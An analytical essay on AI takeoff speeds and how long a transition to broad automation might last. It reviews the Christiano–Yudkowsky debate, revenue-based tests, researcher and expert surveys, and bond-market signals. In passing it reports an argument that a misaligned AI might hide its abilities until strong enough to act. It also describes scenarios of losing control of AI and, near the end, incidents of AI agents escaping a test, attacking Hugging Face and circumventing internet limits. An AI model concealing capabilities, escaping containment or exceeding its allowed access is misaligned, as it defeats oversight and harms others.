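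### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

The short forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development, and AI companies have begun to measure this. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude led, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

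Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace. The task model predicts something similar, so this finding does not necessarily count against the feedback loop. If AI did 26% of research tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, research output would rise at most 1.5-fold with s = 0.3, 1.8-fold with s = 0.5 and 2.5-fold with Davidson's value of 0.67. If AI only matched the researchers' output on each task, the gain would be about 1.35-fold.

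The real gain is probably well below those limits because researchers spend time supervising Claude and may have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Similar bottlenecks limited the gains at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining, which fits the task model. Better AI can increase the amount of work done on the automated tasks, but the number of human researchers doesn't grow with it, so the tasks that still need them soon limit overall progress. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself at 26% automation could therefore become self-sustaining when AI does nearly all the research.

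The evidence would be more informative if Claude led half of Anthropic's research. Research output should then double even if Claude were no more productive than people, as long as the researchers could move to other tasks and had enough computing power. If the pace of progress still hadn't doubled, then Davidson's model probably overestimates how much AI speeds up its own development, and his three-year median is probably too short.

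## Could broad automation arrive before AI has become a very large industry?

Broad automation could still arrive before AI becomes a very large industry, although AI already earns too much for it to arrive while the industry is tiny. OpenAI and Anthropic would need about 75 times their present revenue to earn $10 trillion a year, which is still less than a tenth of world output. Machines that did most paid work would be worth far more. It is unclear whether AI will first spend years earning trillions of dollars or go straight from roughly its present size to broad automation.

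### Why weaker AI should come first

In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the main argument for a gradual takeoff. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, more than five times today's rate.

He argues that somewhat weaker AI should come before AI that can do everything, because a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a better one. The weaker AI should also be nearly as useful, and therefore very valuable. If a company could raise enough money to train AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier another company could probably have raised half as much to train AI that would only transform it, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

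Many earlier changes fit this pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that British output followed a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

A gradual takeoff could still be quick. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for a change that takes decades or centuries and "moderate takeoff" for one that takes months or years. Christiano calls his view slow takeoff, but it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares Davidson's three-year estimate to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is too steep to ski down.

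Christiano's output test is also much harder to pass than the test of whether AI becomes a large industry. Suppose world output grows by 3%, 3%, 10%, 50% and 100% in five successive years. Output grows by only 75% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, short of the doubling that his definition of a gradual takeoff requires. But if AI caused the 50% growth in the fourth year, it would already be an enormous industry.

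### Why the jump might be sudden

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the second step. In comments on the essay, published as a transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argues that nearly the same technology need not have nearly the same effect. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, he says, but far less than 10% of our impact on the world. Our ancestors evolved brains for tasks such as making stone axes and outwitting each other, and those brains turned out to be general enough to design nuclear power plants. If AI researchers find a similarly general method, the systems just before it might have achieved little by comparison.

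He also expects a threshold in AI's ability to improve itself, like the one in a nuclear reactor. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Suppose a million atoms split at the start. If each split causes 0.999 further splits on average, only about 45 atoms will be splitting after 10,000 rounds, but if each causes 1.001, about 22 billion will be. Likewise, a slightly better AI could have vastly greater effects if its improvements were the first to lead to further improvements faster than they ran out.

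Regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until AI can automate most of it. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so faster design would achieve little. He expected governments to hold back self-driving cars too, and thought that places that don't let people build houses wouldn't let AI build them either. Another of his reasons, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that an AI with harmful aims might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act on them.

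Yudkowsky therefore expected output to stay on its trend until it stops abruptly. In his main scenario, this happens when AI that no longer needs anyone's permission kills everyone. The transitional period would then end without people ever having lived in an automated economy.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will try to make AI as useful as they can. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it opens one, its sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one years earlier. Yudkowsky replies that this shows only that AI might develop differently from human intelligence, not that it will develop smoothly.

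Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. In the transcript of his discussion with Yudkowsky, he imagined AI that doubled the speed of the whole field, then doubled it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling took half as long as the last, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year. His view therefore also implies extremely fast change, but after a period in which AI visibly speeds up research.

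He accepted that some governments would block new uses of AI but thought it unlikely that all would. AI could help build factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and power lines, and only some countries would need to allow this. He also thought AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just from what technology companies already spend on research.

They also disagree about where the decisive invention would come from. Yudkowsky's examples of sudden progress include AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano attributes that jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He expects fewer such jumps in an industry that has already invested trillions of dollars, because many companies will have tried the easy improvements. Yudkowsky replies that an industry can spend heavily and still neglect the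 idea that matters. The Wright brothers' airplane, for example, accounted for a tiny share of spending on better transport.

Investment has since moved towards what Christiano predicted. In 2021, he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected this to reach trillions. Four technology companies plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, though this isn't directly comparable because most of it is for buildings and equipment. One large laboratory clearly could no longer transform AI by outspending everyone else, but most of the money could still go to the wrong idea.

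Neither man was certain. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2022 that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave his claim about output a 69% chance, slightly lower than before the debate.

### Using revenue as a test

The gradual and abrupt views are hard to test in advance because both allow AI to improve steadily until shortly before growth becomes explosive. In 2023, Christiano proposed a test based on AI revenue. On the gradual view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins, whereas on the abrupt view it could begin when they earn far less. Each rise in AI revenue without explosive growth is therefore some evidence against the abrupt view.

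To put a number on this, Christiano supposed that an abrupt takeoff could begin at any scale from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. That range covers six powers of ten, and he gave each the same probability. If R is AI's revenue in dollars, the chance that an abrupt takeoff would not have begun yet is

(13 − log₁₀ R) / 6

On the gradual view, the chance of no takeoff by this point is 1, so the odds shift towards that view by a factor of 1 divided by the expression above.

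| Revenue reached without an abrupt takeoff | Chance of this on the abrupt view | Shift in the odds towards the gradual view |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4/6 | 1.5 times |
| $100 billion | 2/6 | 3 times |
| $135 billion | 1.87/6 | 3.2 times |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 times |

AI revenue was about $1 billion when Christiano wrote, so the evidence was weak. Now that revenue is about $135 billion, someone who initially gave the gradual view a 50% chance should raise that to about 76%, and someone who initially gave it 10% should raise that to 26%.

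The result doesn't depend much on the exact revenue figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's run rate at the end of October as $81 billion, and Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) cites a report that put OpenAI's at $50 billion. Their total of $131 billion still gives 3.2. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts the two companies' actual sales from July to September at about $27 billion, or $108 billion a year, which gives about 3.1. Christiano thought costs might be a better measure than revenue, since revenue depends on whether one company sells AI to another or uses it internally. The $725 billion of planned investment would give a little over 5, although some of that money is not for AI.

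Christiano accepts that, until an abrupt takeoff happens, this kind of evidence can only favour the gradual view. If one person predicts that something will happen at noon and another that it could happen at any time during the morning, the second prediction becomes less likely with every hour that passes without it.

### Today's AI could level off

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that his belief in a fast takeoff doesn't predict how much revenue today's AI will earn, because he doesn't regard large language models as early versions of AGI. In his view, their revenue can't count against his belief, just as the rate at which a radioactive substance decays can't count against the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict that rate.

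Byrnes suggests that today's kind of AI could become about as important as the internet or the car and then level off. He expected language models mostly to assist skilled people, not replace them, because the models are good at combining ideas from their training data but poor at forming new ones and building on them indefinitely. AI that could reliably form and build on new ideas would keep working things out without human help. He finds it plausible that AI far surpassing people would arrive no more than a couple of years after knowledge of how to build such a system became widespread. Such AI could also start work much as an educated immigrant does, without waiting for firms to redesign their workplaces.

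He also thought AI's first billion dollars of revenue was almost no evidence. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. He argued that anyone could have predicted AI would earn $1 billion without being AGI, but the claim that it would grow into an industry of more than $100 trillion was controversial and still untested.

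Christiano replied that anyone with a view about takeoff speed is also making predictions about today's AI. If ordinary AI transformed the world before AGI arrived, that would be a gradual takeoff, so anyone who expects an abrupt one must believe that ordinary AI will level off before it transforms the world. He asked Byrnes at what point it would level off, and why AI could earn $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion. He also disputed that AI's success had been obvious in advance, since few people could have been sure that a system trained to imitate text would handle customer support or help programmers.

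A third participant defended Yudkowsky by saying that a shift of this size needn't change the mind of someone who started out confident. Christiano agreed that a single factor of two wouldn't, but pointed out that ten of them are enough to lower a belief from 99.9% to 50%. Someone who dismisses each one as too small will never change their mind.

### How much the revenue shows

How strong the evidence is depends on the scales at which an abrupt takeoff could plausibly have begun. Christiano was willing to raise the top of his range to $100 trillion, and Byrnes's point about translation is a good reason to raise the bottom.

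| Scales at which an abrupt takeoff could begin | Shift in the odds at $135 billion |
|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.2 times |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 times |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 times |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1.1 times |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | none |

The lower rows are closer to what Yudkowsky said beforehand. In 2021, he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI was a big deal ten years later but AGI hadn't arrived, and he could imagine AI companions becoming a $100 billion industry by then. But when Christiano described a world in which AI attracted trillions of dollars in investment and probably earned trillions, Yudkowsky said his model practically prohibited it. By his own account, then, AI's revenue so far is weak evidence against his view, and revenue in the trillions would be strong evidence against it.

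*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. If it tripled every year from $131 billion, it would pass $1 trillion in just under two years and $10 trillion in about four. So even if revenue kept growing this fast, an AI able to do most jobs could arrive within four years, before the industry reached $10 trillion. Christiano thought the most realistic version of the abrupt view was that AGI comes so soon that ordinary AI doesn't have time to become huge. According to a comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, revenue in the tens of trillions would be a sign that takeoff will very likely be gradual, but revenue in the tens or hundreds of billions would be inconclusive.

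Byrnes's view also looks somewhat weaker because language models have kept improving since 2023. The tasks that AI can complete have grown from ones that take a person a few minutes to ones that take about a week. But language models still mainly assist people at work, as he expected. If he is right, the length of the transitional period depends on when someone invents a different kind of AI, and revenue from today's systems is little help in predicting that.

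The test also can't show whether broad automation will ever happen. It compares a gradual takeoff with an abrupt one, but people who think AI will never do most of the economy's work also expected no abrupt takeoff by now. Reaching $135 billion therefore supports their view over Yudkowsky's as strongly as it supports Christiano's.

### Important changes before growth rises

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP is a poor measure of when AI becomes decisive and how quickly that happens. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come years before growth rises, because faster growth requires companies to design and test products, build factories and win customers from established rivals. An AI, or a small group using one, might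 need much less time to gain political or military power. Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

High running costs could also keep a very capable AI from having much effect on the economy. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace most workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best systems secret, in which case neither output nor revenue would reflect what AI could do.

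Kokotajlo suggests judging takeoff by the conditions just before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures have served as warnings, whether the leading AI systems differ from one another, whether people are alarmed about the risks, whether many groups have advanced AI, and whether the world has already become strange. Economic growth can be a poor guide to these conditions. In one of his scenarios, profitable AI has alarmed everyone for years, but products take so long to spread that annual growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. In another, a government takes over a country's largest computing centres and suddenly creates human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour. People soon lose control of it, but because it is so expensive, economic output still doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

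Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Christiano disputed the claim about the trend in the comments, citing estimates that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold over 6,000 years, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the history supported him less than he had thought.

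His argument about delays doesn't depend on the colonial example. It is also a stronger argument about losing control of AI than about broad automation, because people could lose control while they were still doing most of the work. Broad automation would have to show up in what machines produce, though perhaps only several years after AI became able to do the work.

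## How long do forecasters expect the period to last?

Published forecasts imply a transitional period of less than a year to about 70 years. Most forecasters predict when AI will reach some level of ability rather than the length of the period, and their dates depend heavily on how they define that level. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, got two dates 56 years apart for what looks like the same event.

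The lengths below run from the end of 2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales double every year, they will pass smartphone sales then. If their sales grow more slowly, the period will start later and each length will be shorter.

Subtracting one median date from another can mislead, too. Suppose three forecasters expect the period to run from 2028 to 2030, from 2030 to 2060 and from 2040 to 2045. The median start is 2030 and the median end is 2045, which are 15 years apart. But the periods they expect last 2, 30 and 5 years, so the median length is 5 years.

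### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,714 respondents when machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 774 when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work for which being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

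AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the new dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | 50% chance that machines could do every task | 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
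| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If the period starts at the end of 2028, the latest answers imply that it would last about 13 years if it ends when machines could do every task, or about 69 years if it ends when they could do every occupation.

The gap does not mean that researchers expect 56 years to pass between the two events. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it. They point out that only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the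 last. Thinking about such an occupation may well have led them to give later dates.

Another possible explanation, from Sarma and colleagues, is that automating all labour requires deployment as well as ability. Respondents may have taken deployment into account, but the definition explicitly excluded adoption.

A smaller change of wording can also change the dates considerably. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years in which the chance of full automation would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the automation of every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. This difference shows that respondents had no firm date in mind, but it does not explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations,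 because AI Impacts used both formats for each and combined the results.

The date for tasks is probably a better guide to broad automation than the date for occupations, but even it may be too late, because broad automation requires machines to do only most tasks. It could arrive decades before anyone automates the last occupation. But both dates leave out the time firms would need to put the machines to work. Respondents to the 2023 survey seem to have expected some delay. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

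The sample also has limits. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the latest round replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its invitation list from.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry and policy specialists, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of its April and May 2026 survey. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour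 and still count as AGI.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. These answers put the end of the period 21 years after 2028 for experts and 18 for superforecasters.

But these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. If it does, they give it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so their overall chance for 2050 is about 40%, and it would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. An AI might also meet the definition of AGI without automating most of the economy. If it cost five times as much as a person, it would replace few people, and even automating every job that people can do entirely from home would cover less than half of American pay.

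The same panel rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, the level of electricity, and another 35% in total to the two levels above it. That leaves about a 30% chance that AI will rank no higher than level 7, the level of the credit card, which would mean it is still an ordinary successful technology in 2040.

Forecasts are much earlier when AGI is defined much more loosely. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, whose answers appear in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. People still do nearly all paid work, so if AGI in this sense already exists, its arrival did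 not end the transitional period.

According to an earlier report on the LEAP panel, experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected this wording after the blogger titotal criticized it, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains. The average expert had forecast that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened. An expert could give that answer while thinking rapid progress very unlikely, if they were certain that the panel would split 23 to 77.

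### Economists expect little change even with very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey asked separately how capable AI will be and how it will affect the American economy.

One survey asked economists about three possible levels of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it does almost all of the freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably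 as people do today. On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%.

The median economist still expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. Even in the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year in 2050. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or ten million jobs, to AI.

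These forecasts imply that the period would be far from over in 2050, more than 21 years after it began. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the 2050 economy would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' main forecast. In the simple task model, machines would have to take over roughly 15% to 25% of tasks to make the economy that much larger.

The economists' reasons resemble those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expect the period to last decades. The economists mentioned the slow spread of electricity, cars and computers, the years it takes to build power plants and factories, and an ageing population. Some also pointed out that no rich country has ever sustained growth above 10%. But these precedents all come from economies in which machines could not do most tasks, whereas in the rapid scenario they could, for what it costs to employ a person.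 The economists were also unsure of their forecasts, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7% a year.

Karger and colleagues find that disagreement about the economy in 2050 comes mainly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. Two experts who agree on when AGI will arrive could therefore still disagree by decades about when the transitional period ends.

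### Forecasts of a few years and of several decades

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, makes some of the shortest forecasts. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and takes over AI research. By the end of that year, this leads to superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people at everything. Measured by sales, the transitional period would be very short, although building more factories and robots would still take time.

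The scenario was never quite a median forecast, and when it came out, Kokotajlo thought 2028 slightly more likely. Late in 2025, the group changed its forecasts to later dates. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved the dates earlier, after finding that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling every four to four and a half months.

Such forecasts depend on AI taking over AI research, and companies have already given it much of the routine work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code it merged as of November 2026. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents did 5.7 days of work for every day of human work. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect a long wait should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Whether that has happened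 depends on how automation is measured. Anthropic says AI at least "collaborates" on over 90% of its research work, but Claude led only 26% of it in August.

Other forecasters doubt that this will speed up progress much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median among superforecasters was 8%.

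Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, think the remaining abilities will take much longer. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil estimated that remote work would be fully automated around 2045, about 16 years after the end of 2028. He argued that people find some abilities easy, such as acting sensibly over a long period in an unfamiliar situation, only because those abilities evolved over a very long time. He thought machines may need far more computing power to match them. He also doubted that AI could greatly speed up research by thinking alone, since researchers need computing power to run experiments.

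Erdil and Besiroglu expect a long period, but they think it could end in very fast change. They estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, as cited by Karger and colleagues.

| Forecast | What counts as the end | Date | Length from the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | superintelligence | end of 2027 | ends before it starts |
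| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | machines could do every task | 2042 | 13 years |
| Erdil | AI could do all remote work | about 2045 | 16 years |
| Superforecasters | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | 18 years |
| Panel of AI experts | the same | 2050, if before 2100 | 21 years |
| Economists, rapid scenario | machines do most work | after 2050 | over 21 years |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | machines could do every occupation | 2098 | 69 years |

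Only the economists' row includes the time firms would need to adopt the technology. Davidson's median of three years isn't in the table because he counts from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, which may be before or after 2028.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030. But the workers required only minimally sufficient quality, so this forecast is compatible with the expert panel's date of 2050 for AI that beats top professionals.

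Mertens and colleagues also found that AI was improving gradually at many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps at a few. If that continues, forecasters should have some warning before AI can do most office work.

### What bond and share prices imply

Investors have money at stake, so market prices might give a better forecast than surveys. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expect AI to make them much richer soon have little reason to save and would want to borrow and spend. People who expect AI to kill them soon would also save less. Either belief would push up interest rates, so low long-term rates would suggest that investors don't expect either outcome soon.

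One common formula sets the interest rate after inflation equal to people's impatience plus the growth they expect in their spending. If impatience adds 1% and spending grows by 2% a year, the rate is 3%. If spending instead grows by 2% a year for ten years and then, in an AI boom, by 20% a year for twenty, growth averages 14% over the 30 years and the 30-year rate should be about 15%.

Investors who are unsure which of the two futures to expect would set a price between the two. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 at an interest rate of 3% but only $1.50 at 15%. If each future has a 50% chance, the bond is worth about $21, which corresponds to a rate of 5.3%.

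| Chance of the boom | Interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 15% |

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in 2025. A rate that low is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that an economic boom will probably come within ten years. But a 10% or 20% chance of one would raise the rate by less than one percentage point, and government borrowing or changes in how much people want to save can easily move it that much.

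The inference also assumes that bondholders would share in the boom. If people expected AI to take their jobs while a few companies kept the gains, many would save more, and rates could fall. Traders who disagree with the market may also have to wait years to be proved right, so they have little incentive to correct the price.

Share prices are even weaker evidence of how long the period will last. If investors value an AI company at $1 trillion and want a return of 8% a year, it would have to earn about $80 billion a year indefinitely, which is possible for a large company in an ordinary industry. The world's workers earn more than $50 trillion a year, so a company that earned even 1% of that by replacing them would make over $500 billion. High valuations therefore imply that AI will be a large and profitable industry, but not that it will automate most work. They are also consistent with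 automation on that scale, because competition could pass most of the gains to customers. Sarma and colleagues regard investment as a signal about AI progress, though they use it to inform near-term decisions.

### How the forecasts have fared

The expert panel has recently been too cautious. In spring 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time were 1.5 hours long. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long they would be by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In under three weeks, the record had risen by most of what the panel expected for the whole year, although the model existed somewhat before METR published its result.

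The median expert also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. AI may already be able to do this. In METR's November test, the newest models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about a working week. If the tasks they can complete 80% of the time are a quarter as long, those tasks take about ten hours. This conversion between two different tests is rough, but if the panel was several years too late on such a closely related question, that is a reason to think its date for AGI is too late as well.

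The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. If everything after April 2025 happened at that speed, a superhuman AI programmer would arrive in early 2028 and superintelligence around the middle of 2029. The scenario would be about a year and a half late, but the transitional period would still last only months.

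AI researchers' past survey forecasts have erred in both directions. Their forecast date for machines that could do every task moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years. But when Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 specific tasks with those from 2016, 15 had moved later and three earlier. Respondents may have become more optimistic about AI overall while finding specific tasks harder than expected.

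None of this tests a forecast of the period's length. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have no resolved predictions to check their accuracy against. Forecasters' success at predicting next year's test scores is some evidence of good judgement about AI, but little evidence that they can predict how quickly hospitals or builders will use it.

### What a deliberate slowdown would change

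Many of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. When AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate a date for the automation of every task, it told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate from a past trend. Members of the other panels could allow for a slowdown, but they answered before the incidents of summer 2026 made a slowdown more plausible.

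In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused more training in September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses were short, and OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that pauses for two weeks loses about 4% of a year's work, while a rival that keeps training may lose none.

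On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that society would have an extra year or two to prepare, and said he wanted independent organisations to help evaluate the models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the pace should slow, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little. He said that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since each of them could stop on its own. In the Cybernews poll, almost 40% of researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, in an article carried in Greek by Insider.gr, called safety an increasingly direct constraint on the development of leading models.

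A slowdown lengthens the transitional period only if it delays the end more than the start. Suppose the period would otherwise run from the end of 2028 to the end of 2034. If companies delay new models by two years but sales of existing ones grow as before, the period ends two years later and lasts eight years instead of six. If weaker models also set sales growth back by a year, the period starts a year later and lasts seven years. If the start and end both come two years later, it still lasts six years, although people have more time before it begins.

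If companies stopped training their largest models but kept buying chips and improving algorithms, they could also make up some of the lost time when they resumed. A limit on research and chip purchases would prevent this, but it would be harder to agree on and enforce.

Two extra years would matter most if the period is short. They would add two thirds to Davidson's three-year median, but less than a tenth to the 21 years implied by the expert panel.
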